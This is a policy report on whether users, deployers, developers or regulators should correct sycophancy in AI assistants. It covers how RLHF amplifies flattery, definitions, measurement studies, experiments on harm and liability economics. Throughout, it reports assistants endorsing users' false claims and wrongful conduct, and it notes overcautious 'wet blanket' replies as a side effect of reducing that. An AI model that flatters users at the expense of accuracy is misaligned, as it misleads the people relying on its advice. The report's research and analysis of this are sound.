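# Who Should Correct Known Behavioural Flaws in Deployed AI Assistants

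## What a known behavioural flaw is, and who can act on it

An AI assistant is a conversational product that answers questions, drafts text and gives advice. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two examples. Each runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one word at a time. The company that trains the model, called its developer, largely determines how the assistant treats its users.

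AI assistants make factual errors, but they also have flaws in how they behave toward users. The flaw researchers have studied most is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, praise them or validate what they say at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update was "overly flattering or agreeable" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The people who use the assistant, the companies that build products on the model and the developer could each act on such a flaw, or a public authority could compel one of them to act. Deciding who should act requires some knowledge of what causes the flaw.

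### How an assistant gets its manner

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a vast body of text and the model picks up the statistical patterns in it. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains for lay readers that the model can then take the start of a sentence and produce a likely next word, and another after that. At this stage the model has absorbed a lot of information but is poor at conversation. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

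The assistant's manner comes from later training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in two steps. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example answers that people or earlier models wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI combines many scores, or reward signals, which measure whether the answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it.

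Developers collect human preferences by having a person read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Nobody can do this for the millions of answers that training produces, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

An invented example shows how flattery can get into an assistant's answers. A woman writes that she wants to quit her job and put her savings into a shop for left-handed scissors, and asks what the assistant thinks. One candidate answer calls the plan brave and the niche overlooked. Another asks how many pairs she would have to sell each month to cover the rent, and suggests trying a market stall first. Most raters who compare the two can tell that the second is more useful, but the first is pleasant to read, and in this example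 it wins 60 out of 100 comparisons.

Such votes are usually turned into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's reward minus B's. A 60% win rate for A gives d ≈ 0.41. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. In the idealised case, the optimal probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the model could give only these two answers and initially gave the flattering one, A, 40% of the time. Although raters preferred flattery only mildly and no one asked for it, the model would flatter 50% of the time with β at 1 and 69% with β at 3.

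In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that optimising for a reward model's scores increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones, and decreases it when they are under-represented. To measure how often reward models favour sycophancy, they added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions and generated, for each, 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers higher scores on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, a crude form of optimisation. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest. Commercial developers use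 their own reward models, so the share for ChatGPT or Claude could be quite different.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose in a dataset from Anthropic. Later work at Meta suggests this preference for agreement is weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings, including the Anthropic one. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right, and agreeing in those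 cases is not a flaw.

When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, an open website where people vote on answers, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while the five-country annotators leaned slightly against it. Whether people prefer flattery therefore depends a good deal on who does the rating and what instructions they get, and the developer decides both.

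Human ratings are also no longer the only source of reward. Anthropic uses a written statement of principles to generate training examples and rank answers (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Written principles can also lead to flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading rules for attractive values such as supportiveness. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on 20 such sets of rules, a small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, against 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce this result, so the experiment shows that written principles can cause flattery, but not how often developers cause it this way by accident.

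The same study found a larger effect that needs no training. Many assistants keep a profile of the user and feed it to the model along with the question. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, and the test measures sensitivity rather than what happens in ordinary use. Still, it means part of the flaw can come from how a company builds the product around the model.

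### When a flaw counts as known

A behavioural flaw, as this report uses the term, is a tendency rather than a single mistake. Giving the wrong date for a battle is a mistake, but an assistant has a tendency if, across many subjects, it gives the right answer and then drops it as soon as the user proposes another. Shapira and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of sycophancy. They take a set of prompts in which the user conveys a false belief and measure the average probability that the model endorses it. They attribute errors the model would make without any hint of the user's opinion to lack of competence. In practice, testing for sycophancy means asking the same question many times, with and without the user's opinion, and comparing the answers. One transcript is not enough to establish the tendency or rule it out.

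Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat agreement as sycophantic only when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If the woman with the scissors shop has read her lease correctly, the assistant should tell her so. A count of how often an assistant agrees is therefore of little use until someone has checked how often the users were right.

A flaw is *known* when the developer has learned of it, from its own tests or from outside reports. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It flagged sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026. A company that has published such figures can hardly claim not to know about the flaw. An example of an outside report is the journalist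 Kashmir Hill's article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", which prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy at OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how they intend their assistants to behave, so outsiders can tell whether flattery is a flaw or a design choice. OpenAI's Model Spec lists avoiding sycophancy among the assistant's default behaviours. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives as one reason for publishing it that outsiders can then check whether an odd habit is "a bug or a feature". The post adds that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that the company treats such a conflict as a serious bug. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should avoid being sycophantic. It also promises openness about departures from Anthropic's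 intentions in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Sycophancy in ChatGPT and Claude is therefore unintended, but people can still disagree about how much of it remains and what side effects removing it would have. One side effect can be another fault. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 records markedly less sycophancy than in the previous version alongside slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging or moralising ones.

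### What each party can change

Often another company, the deployer, builds a product for users on the developer's model. A bank's customer-service chatbot is a typical case. Public authorities are outside this chain and act on the companies in it.

| Party | What it can change | Whom the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| User | Wording of the question, settings, choice of product | That user |
| Deployer | System prompt, interface, warnings | Users of that product |
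| Developer | Training data, rewards, release, rollback | Everyone who uses the new version |
| Regulator or court | Duties, penalties, orders | Companies under its authority and, through them, their users |

Anthropic calls the deployer an "operator", while OpenAI's Model Spec calls it a "developer", a word that in this field more often means the company that trains the model. One company can also both train and deploy a model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

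A user's settings can include standing instructions, which ChatGPT calls custom instructions, and a choice of personality. These settings work within limits set by others. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic sets the outer bounds on Claude's behaviour, operators adjust it within those bounds, and users adjust it further as far as the operator permits. The operator's main tool is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user often cannot see. An operator can therefore reduce flattery for all its customers by adding a paragraph to the system prompt. It can also stop a customer from reducing flattery through their own settings.

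A deployer can also make a flaw worse. OpenAI separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Avoiding sycophancy is one of the defaults. Context alone can change the model's tone, but a departure from truthfulness requires an explicit instruction. The deployer of a companion app could write such an instruction to get constant encouragement. The deployer would then be causing the flattery, and retraining the underlying model might not remove it.

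The deployer usually cannot change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its responses. A company that downloads an openly published model and trains it further has become the developer of its own version. The developer controls the weights and everything that goes into producing them. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, mentions the choice of training data and model architecture among the developer's tools. The developer also decides what to release and can restore an older version, which is called a rollback.

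A developer's release reaches a great many people at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and most people never change a default. But a release doesn't always reach every product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, announced a new default model for users of the free service and the cheapest subscription. People who used GPT-5.6 through the coding tool Codex or through ChatGPT Work stayed on versions from July. When a developer says it has fixed a flaw, the fix may therefore apply to only some of its products.

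Regulators and courts can fine a company, require it to test for a flaw, order a change or forbid a use, but they cannot edit a model themselves. Wang and Kantarcioglu note that some US states have banned the use of AI in mental health therapy, which removes a setting where flattery is dangerous but does not change the model. An order to correct the behaviour itself must be directed at someone who can carry it out.

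### Three questions inside "responsibility"

The companies and the researchers all use the word "responsible", but they seem to contradict one another. Askell and colleagues call Anthropic the entity that "trains and is ultimately responsible for Claude", and also write that operators take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. OpenAI accepted that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". Wang and Kantarcioglu, in advice to individuals, write that users "remain fully responsible for the final content".

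Most of the contradiction goes away once we ask what the responsibility is for. Suppose the woman takes the flattering answer, opens the shop and loses her savings. Someone may have to change the assistant so that it stops encouraging people in her position. Someone has to bear the loss, either the woman or a company that compensates her. And someone may deserve blame for carelessness, either in releasing the assistant or in trusting it. Advising users to check what they read is sensible, but it doesn't settle who has any of these responsibilities. In particular, even if the woman was careless, that doesn't make her able to retrain the model.

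The party to blame for a flaw, the party able to correct it and the party that pays for the harm can easily be different. A developer that tested with reasonable care and missed the flaw may not deserve blame for the release, but may still be the only one able to remove the flaw once reports come in. An insurer may pay even though it did nothing wrong and cannot correct the flaw. A company can also pay every claimant in full without changing the assistant, so later users get the same answer.

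The rest of this report is about who must fix the flaw. Who is to blame has little bearing on that question, and who pays for the losses matters mainly as an incentive. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to spend money on preventing losses. That reason is weaker if the losses stay with users, who have the strongest interest in a correction but cannot make it themselves.

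## Establishing that the behaviour is a flaw and does harm

A regulator who orders a company to change how its assistant talks needs a definition that separates sycophancy from kindness, and evidence that sycophancy leaves people worse off. Without these, the regulator can't answer the objection that manner is a matter of taste, and that a company may reasonably sell a blunt adviser to people who want one and a kind adviser to others. Researchers have done a good deal of work on both the definition and the evidence, but they disagree about how much the definition should cover, and their evidence is much better for small everyday harms than for grave ones.

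### Agreeing with a claim and affirming a person

Suppose the woman who wants to open the scissors shop writes that a third of all people are left-handed, and the assistant builds her sales forecast on that figure. Anyone can show that the assistant went along with a false claim, because the real share is about a tenth. But if the assistant tells her that leaving her job shows real courage and that she owes it to herself to try, nobody can look up whether that is true.

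*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy for this general affirmation of users, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. An assistant can affirm users in this way even while disagreeing with them. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user but still tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

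A test for false agreement can miss social sycophancy altogether. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with open agreement with checkable errors, but only 12 with open praise of the user's character or abilities. It also notes that two standard tests rank Google's Gemini at opposite ends. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures how readily a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of the user's framing in requests for advice. Both results can be right, so a developer could train its model to hold firm on facts and truthfully report less sycophancy while the assistant kept telling people they had behaved well toward their friends.

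Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. But the researchers disagreed widely when they rated 24 specific behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back received the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and deferential language averaged 0.21, close to neutral. A court that relies on one expert's idea of sycophancy may find that the next expert rejects it, so it is safer to describe the behaviour itself.

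### A test for telling warmth from sycophancy

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a rule for individual answers. An answer is sycophantic only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. There is a user cue, meaning that the user states or implies a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
2. There is an alignment shift, meaning that the answer moves meaningfully toward the cue, for instance by endorsing it or by proceeding as if it were true. A friendly tone alone does not count.
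3. There is normative degradation, meaning that the shift makes the answer less sound. It may get facts wrong, leave a doubtful premise unexamined, express too much certainty, abandon independent reasoning, omit a needed correction or leave out relevant alternatives.

In one of their examples of acceptable warmth, a user feels embarrassed after a presentation and asks for reassurance and honesty. The assistant replies that the embarrassment makes sense and that one awkward presentation does not define the user's ability. It then suggests picking one or two concrete moments to improve. The answer moves toward the user's cue, but the assessment stays measured and the user learns what to do next, so the answer does not meet the third condition and is not sycophantic.

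In another example, a user says that their advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to their paper is already clear enough for a top conference. The assistant agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious, calls the introduction ready and advises against spending much time on revision. This answer meets all three conditions because it is uncertain whether the introduction is ready, and nothing in the exchange supports the assistant's confidence. The assistant could have been just as pleasant while praising the introduction's strengths and suggesting that the user check for objections reviewers are likely to raise.

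Under this rule, a response can be sycophantic without being pleasant. For example, a user might insist that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea, and the assistant might tell them they are probably right and should stop pushing it. A filter that detects compliments would miss this response, even though the assistant has treated a guess about other people's feelings as a fact.

Checking the second condition requires the usual comparison of answers with and without the user's opinion. In Li and colleagues' neutral version of the meeting question, the user says only that people were quiet and asks how to interpret that. If the assistant gives several possible explanations for the silence in the neutral version, but only the gloomy one when the user has already settled on it, the user's opinion probably caused the difference.

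The rule has had only a small trial so far. Three people, two of whom wrote the paper, separately labelled 48 invented exchanges. Pairs of labellers agreed on the final verdict 86.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67. They agreed least about whether the user had given a cue at all (0.46) and most about whether the answer had become less sound (0.72), though the second might seem the harder judgment. These results are decent for a pilot, but an authority that wanted to penalise individual answers would need a larger trial with independent labellers and real conversations.

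Some researchers would define sycophancy more broadly, to include any behaviour that aims to please, whether or not it misleads. That may suit exploratory research, but the narrower rule is better for compulsory correction. Gushing praise that doesn't mislead the user may be irritating, but a company can reasonably treat it as a question of style.

### How often assistants do it

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, with human judgments. In their summary, they report that the models endorsed the user's action "49% more often than humans" on 3,027 general requests for advice. In the detailed results, they give the figure as 48%. Their chart labels each model with its difference from a human rate of 39%, so these figures appear to be percentage points. If so, the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time, more than twice as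 often as people did.

The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had ruled against the writer, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the action in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as lying about having sent documents or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

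These rates count only answers that clearly take a side. On the general advice questions, the median model's rate is based on 885 of a possible 3,027 answers. The 87% therefore applies only when a model gives a verdict, and is not the share of all advice that is sycophantic. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues defend this choice as conservative, because an answer that offers suggestions without questioning the user's account can also affirm it. They report similar findings when they count such implicit affirmation too.

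The human baseline has also been criticised. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argues that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied that any single human baseline is imperfect, because users treat one assistant as adviser, editor and neutral observer at once. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the dispute, and their findings held when they used paid online raters instead. Meng's point weakens any claim that assistants flatter more than a friend would, but it does less to excuse a particular misleading answer, because that answer still misleads the user even if friends would have said the same.

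Most of these measurements also depend on a second model to grade the answers. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) compared such grades with human ones for relationship advice. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash came closer to the human scores when grading GPT-5 Mini's answers than when grading Gemini 3 Flash's. A grader that is more accurate on one assistant's answers than on another's can distort a comparison between companies, so people should score a sample from every assistant in the comparison.

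A test that stops after one answer would also miss much of the sycophancy that appears when users push back. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing sycophancy in 18% of Claude's guidance conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not.

### What experiments show about harm

Frequent affirmation would do little damage if people discounted it. Cheng and colleagues tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves on one side of a dispute. Reddit users had judged that side wrong, but GPT-4o had supported it. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their past with an assistant that the researchers had set up to affirm or to disapprove. The affirming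 version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants did.

After the live conversations, people in the affirming group rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a reduction of about 10%. In the imagined disputes, willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like had no significant effect on these judgments, so friendliness is unlikely to explain the results.

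The imagined disputes are less realistic, but they give better evidence that affirmation made people's judgment worse, because outsiders had already found the person's conduct wrong. In the live conversations, nobody knew who was right, so some participants may have deserved the support they got.

Both comparisons also lack a neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, so they compared affirmation with disapproval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people humbler, rather than from affirmation making them more stubborn.

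*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with a total of 3,075 participants. The research included a neutral assistant, built by using a second call to the model to strip validating language from its answers.

| Participants | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 228 | Rated the support they would want from an AI system or from someone close | They wanted more emotional support and validation from people, with no clear difference for practical advice |
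| 391 | Discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant | The sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support and validation, but not for information |
| 592 | Had such a discussion, then predicted a talk with a friend, partner or relative | The sycophantic group expected to need more effort to be understood |
| 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or none | The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-life social contact than the neutral group |
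| 500 | Tried all three assistants, unlabelled, and chose one to continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |

The three-week study is the most informative about harm, and the effects it found are small. Satisfaction with social contact, which the researchers had preregistered as an exploratory measure, averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Only one of the four primary outcomes changed: people in the sycophantic group came closer to preferring the assistant over friends and family for personal advice. They did not feel less understood by other people, become less intellectually humble or rate themselves significantly higher than others. They also did not spend less time with people or report different emotional well-being. The conversations covered topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep,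 so the average effect in ordinary use may be even smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is a fair reason for a regulator to care, but no individual user could prove a loss from such an average.

A further study by the same group, with 1,099 participants, included the neutral condition missing from Cheng and colleagues' work. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic assistant blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blaming someone else is different from refusing to apologise, but it makes it more plausible that the critical replies produced part of the difference.

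The 54.6% who chose the sycophantic assistant mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so their choice gives only limited support to the argument from taste. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also often called affirming models "objective" or "fair". Some users knowingly value affirmation, but someone who believes they are getting an impartial opinion has not chosen flattery.

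The most substantial evidence against a general claim of harm is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 participants a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as allocating investments or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided after talking to an ordinary assistant, a more sycophantic one or no assistant. The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, it drew people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation, and accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved by 0.12. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

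A high measured rate of sycophancy does not by itself prove that an assistant leaves its users worse off than they would be without one. But someone deciding whether to demand a correction needs to compare the assistant with a less sycophantic version of itself. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the assistant much more sycophantic than products on the market, the moderating effect shrank until the result was statistically indistinguishable from having no conversation. Sycophancy seems to have deprived users of some of the benefit of good advice. The experiment does not show how much they would gain if a developer reduced sycophancy below today's level.

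### The missing human evidence, and the gravest harms

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) argues that sycophancy research claims more than it has measured. The paper identifies five methods of testing for sycophancy, including asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and telling the model about the user's background. None of the studies it reviews measured how people perceive the answers. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" might be deferring to the user, or it might be unstable. Where no humans have judged the behaviour, the paper recommends a more modest term such as "agreeableness bias".

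Batzner and colleagues first presented this critique at a workshop in 2025, before the experiments on conflicts and relationships had appeared. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read chatbot conversations and rate the chatbot. The ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. People can therefore recognise sycophancy, at least when they read someone else's conversation. But whether users recognise sycophancy is a poor test of harm if the people whose judgment an assistant has distorted describe that assistant as fair. The critique still applies to any file that contains only benchmark scores, because they can establish how a model behaves under test but not what happens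 to its users.

Establishing that sycophancy causes psychosis, self-harm or suicide is much harder. *Georgetown Law's AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists reported harms of this kind, along with financial and medical ones, drawing on media coverage, academic research and public reporting, but it acknowledges "significant gaps" in understanding the causes and effects. Newspaper accounts and court complaints can show in detail what an assistant wrote to someone in a crisis. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, and journalists have good reason to report the most alarming cases. Neither source gives the number of similar users who came to no harm.

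ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann. With that many users, some will become seriously ill while using it regardless of what it says, and people who are already becoming ill may use it more often. Ibrahim and colleagues note that surveys link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but that it is unclear which causes the other. Experiments cannot easily settle this, since no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a flattering chatbot. Cheng and colleagues kept to fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants. The fact that such experiments have not shown clinical harm is therefore only weak evidence that chatbots do not cause it.

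Better evidence would compare the complete conversation logs and medical histories of the people in these reports with those of similar people who used the assistant less or used a less sycophantic version. Until someone collects that evidence, a regulator can treat the reports as a reason to investigate, and perhaps to take precautions where someone could die, but it should not present them as a measure of risk.

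### What to have on file

The file should start with a definition narrow enough to test. California bill SB 1119 covers behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice", but, as Ye and colleagues point out, someone still has to find out which behaviours do that. A more useful entry would be: "When users describe a conflict and ask whether they acted wrongly, the assistant endorses their conduct without examining doubtful parts of their account."

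The file should next give a measured rate for that behaviour in a named version of the assistant, with the number of conversations and which answers the count excludes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives a clear example for factual questions, the rate at which a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects. That rate would not work for the definition above, which has to be tested on conversations about conflicts. The file should also record who or what graded the answers and how often human graders agreed.

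The evidence of harm has to concern the behaviour described in the complaint. Cheng and colleagues' experiments could support a complaint about advice on conflicts, but not a claim that the assistant causes delusions. If the only evidence is a set of press reports, the file should record that.

Finally, the file needs a date by which the developer knew of the flaw. Ye and colleagues note that OpenAI's specification already had a section on sycophancy in February 2025, though it dealt mainly with users' opinions and claims. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update that April shows that it also knew about flattery. Cheng and colleagues' preprint on the habit of endorsing users' conduct in disputes was public from October 2025. Publication does not prove that a developer read it, so an outsider who finds a flaw should send the results to the company and keep a dated copy of the letter. The company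 may have known earlier from its own tests or from complaints. Georgetown Law suggests asking for those records, and for any experiments on whether sycophancy keeps users coming back, but usually only an authority with the power to demand documents will get them. If the date relates to an earlier version of the assistant, the file should include a new test showing that the current version still has the flaw.

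## Comparing the parties by cost, capacity and benefit

A regulator with complete information about a flaw still has to decide who should correct it. Economists of law compare what prevention would cost each party, while philosophers look at how each party is connected to the harm. Both approaches usually make the developer responsible for correcting sycophancy in an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, but this result depends on assumptions that don't hold for every flaw or product.

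### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, the loss should fall on the one that could have done so more cheaply, known as the least-cost avoider. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain the reasoning in an encyclopedia article. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree in advance that the least-cost avoider should take the precaution. Hundreds of millions of users can't negotiate with OpenAI about flattery, so the law has to imitate the bargain they would have made.

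*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) shows how the law can leave prevention to the party for whom it costs more. Suppose an injurer could avoid a $100 accident by spending $5, and the victim could avoid it by spending $50. If victims who fail to protect themselves get no compensation, the injurer may rely on the victim to act, and preventing the accident then costs $45 more than necessary. A developer that answers complaints about flattery by recommending a custom instruction may be doing the same thing. The fact that users can protect themselves doesn't prove that they are the right people to do it.

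Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, a court decides which party is better placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result, rather than calculating the ideal precaution itself. They imagine a product that makes the user's leg fall off in 0.0001% of cases. A warning does little for buyers who have no close substitute and can't tell whether they will be harmed, but the manufacturer can look for a safer design or a way to identify the people at risk. A notice that an assistant is sometimes too agreeable has the same weakness, because users still can't tell which answers to distrust.

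*The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of work by the economist Mario Rizzo, objects that courts in a changing world lack the information to identify which party could avoid a harm at lower cost. Developers do know far more than courts about what retraining costs. The objection is serious when the parties' costs are close, but weaker when one party's costs are many times the other's.

### When both sides can take care

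After identifying the cheapest avoider, we still need to decide whether a precaution is worth taking. US lawyers often do this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its lines. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank because its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that a party should take a precaution if the burden of taking it, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

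Hand applied this formula to the barge's owner, who was also a victim. The owner recovered all the damages from the collision but only two thirds of those from the sinking, which an attendant could have prevented. Under the formula, users as well as developers may therefore have to take care.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) proves that dividing the loss can't give everyone perfect incentives. Drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss from accidents to drive or walk the right amount, but they can't both do so. A workable rule leaves each side with some reason to take care. Making the developer pay gives it a reason to correct the model, but users would have less reason to check what they read if the developer compensated them for every loss regardless of how they behaved.

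*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends Shavell's approach to the companies that supply AI. Where several of them can reduce a harm, exempting one encourages it to spend too little on prevention. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when automated systems contribute to unlawful discrimination in important decisions. The law does not cover flattery, but a legislature could use the same method for it.

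### A worked example

Suppose a share *a* of users adopt a workaround that removes a share *e* of the harm each of them would otherwise suffer. Then 1 − *ae* of the total harm remains. If 10% of users adopt a workaround that is 60% effective, 94% of the harm remains. Even if everyone adopts it, 40% remains. These percentages and the dollar figures below are illustrative, and the next section covers how well real workarounds perform.

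If 500 million users each spent five minutes learning the workaround, they would spend about 42 million hours in total. Suppose an hour of their time is worth $10, and flattery leads one user in 1,000 each year into a decision that costs them $200. The expected annual loss is then 20 cents per user, or $100 million in total. Suppose also that the developer could remove half the harm for everyone by spending $20 million on retraining and testing.

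| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented in a year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user in ten learns the workaround | $42 million | $6 million | −$36 million |
| Every user learns it | $417 million | $60 million | −$357 million |
| Developer retrains the model | $20 million | $50 million | +$30 million |

For the average user, learning the workaround takes 83 cents' worth of time and prevents 12 cents' worth of harm. Under the Hand formula, a user who skips it is not negligent, but a developer who fails to retrain the model is. Learning the workaround would take 900 million users a total of 75 million hours, while the cost of retraining hardly depends on the number of users.

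The result depends heavily on the size of the harm, which researchers have not measured well. If the harm were below $40 million a year, or 8 cents per user, retraining would cost more than it saved in the first year. The same would happen if the developer had to repeat the work for three new models a year, or if retraining removed less than a fifth of the harm.

Side effects could reverse the result even more easily. If each user valued the corrected assistant at 6 cents a year less, perhaps because it was duller or raised needless objections, the $30 million gain would disappear. Opponents of a compulsory correction should therefore first examine its effects on the rest of the assistant's behaviour.

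A quick workaround could also beat retraining. If every user took 20 seconds to find a switch and then used it, their time would cost $28 million and the switch would prevent $60 million in harm. If only one user in ten found it, it would prevent just $6 million in harm. Reaching everyone requires turning the switch on by default, which only the companies can do.

In a small product, the deployer may be the least-cost avoider. A customer-service assistant with 200,000 users and the same rate of harm would cause losses of $40,000 a year, too little to justify a $20 million retraining programme. If the deployer spent $2,000 on a better system prompt that removed 30% of the harm, it would prevent $12,000 in losses a year.

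Averages also hide the people who have the most to lose. The woman planning the scissors shop might have $30,000 at stake, in which case five minutes would be worth spending if it lowered her chance of losing the money by even 1 in 36,000. The formula 1 − *ae* assumes that people who adopt workarounds face the same risk as everyone else. A later section examines how the result differs between groups.

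### Cause, fault, capacity and ties

Cost comparisons leave out how the problem arose. A bystander might repair some damage more cheaply than the person who caused it, but few people would conclude that the bystander should always do the work. In *Distributing Responsibilities*, the political theorist David Miller (2001) considers four grounds for what he calls remedial responsibility, a special obligation to put a bad situation right: having caused the situation, being morally at fault for it, being able to remedy it, and having ties of community with the people affected.

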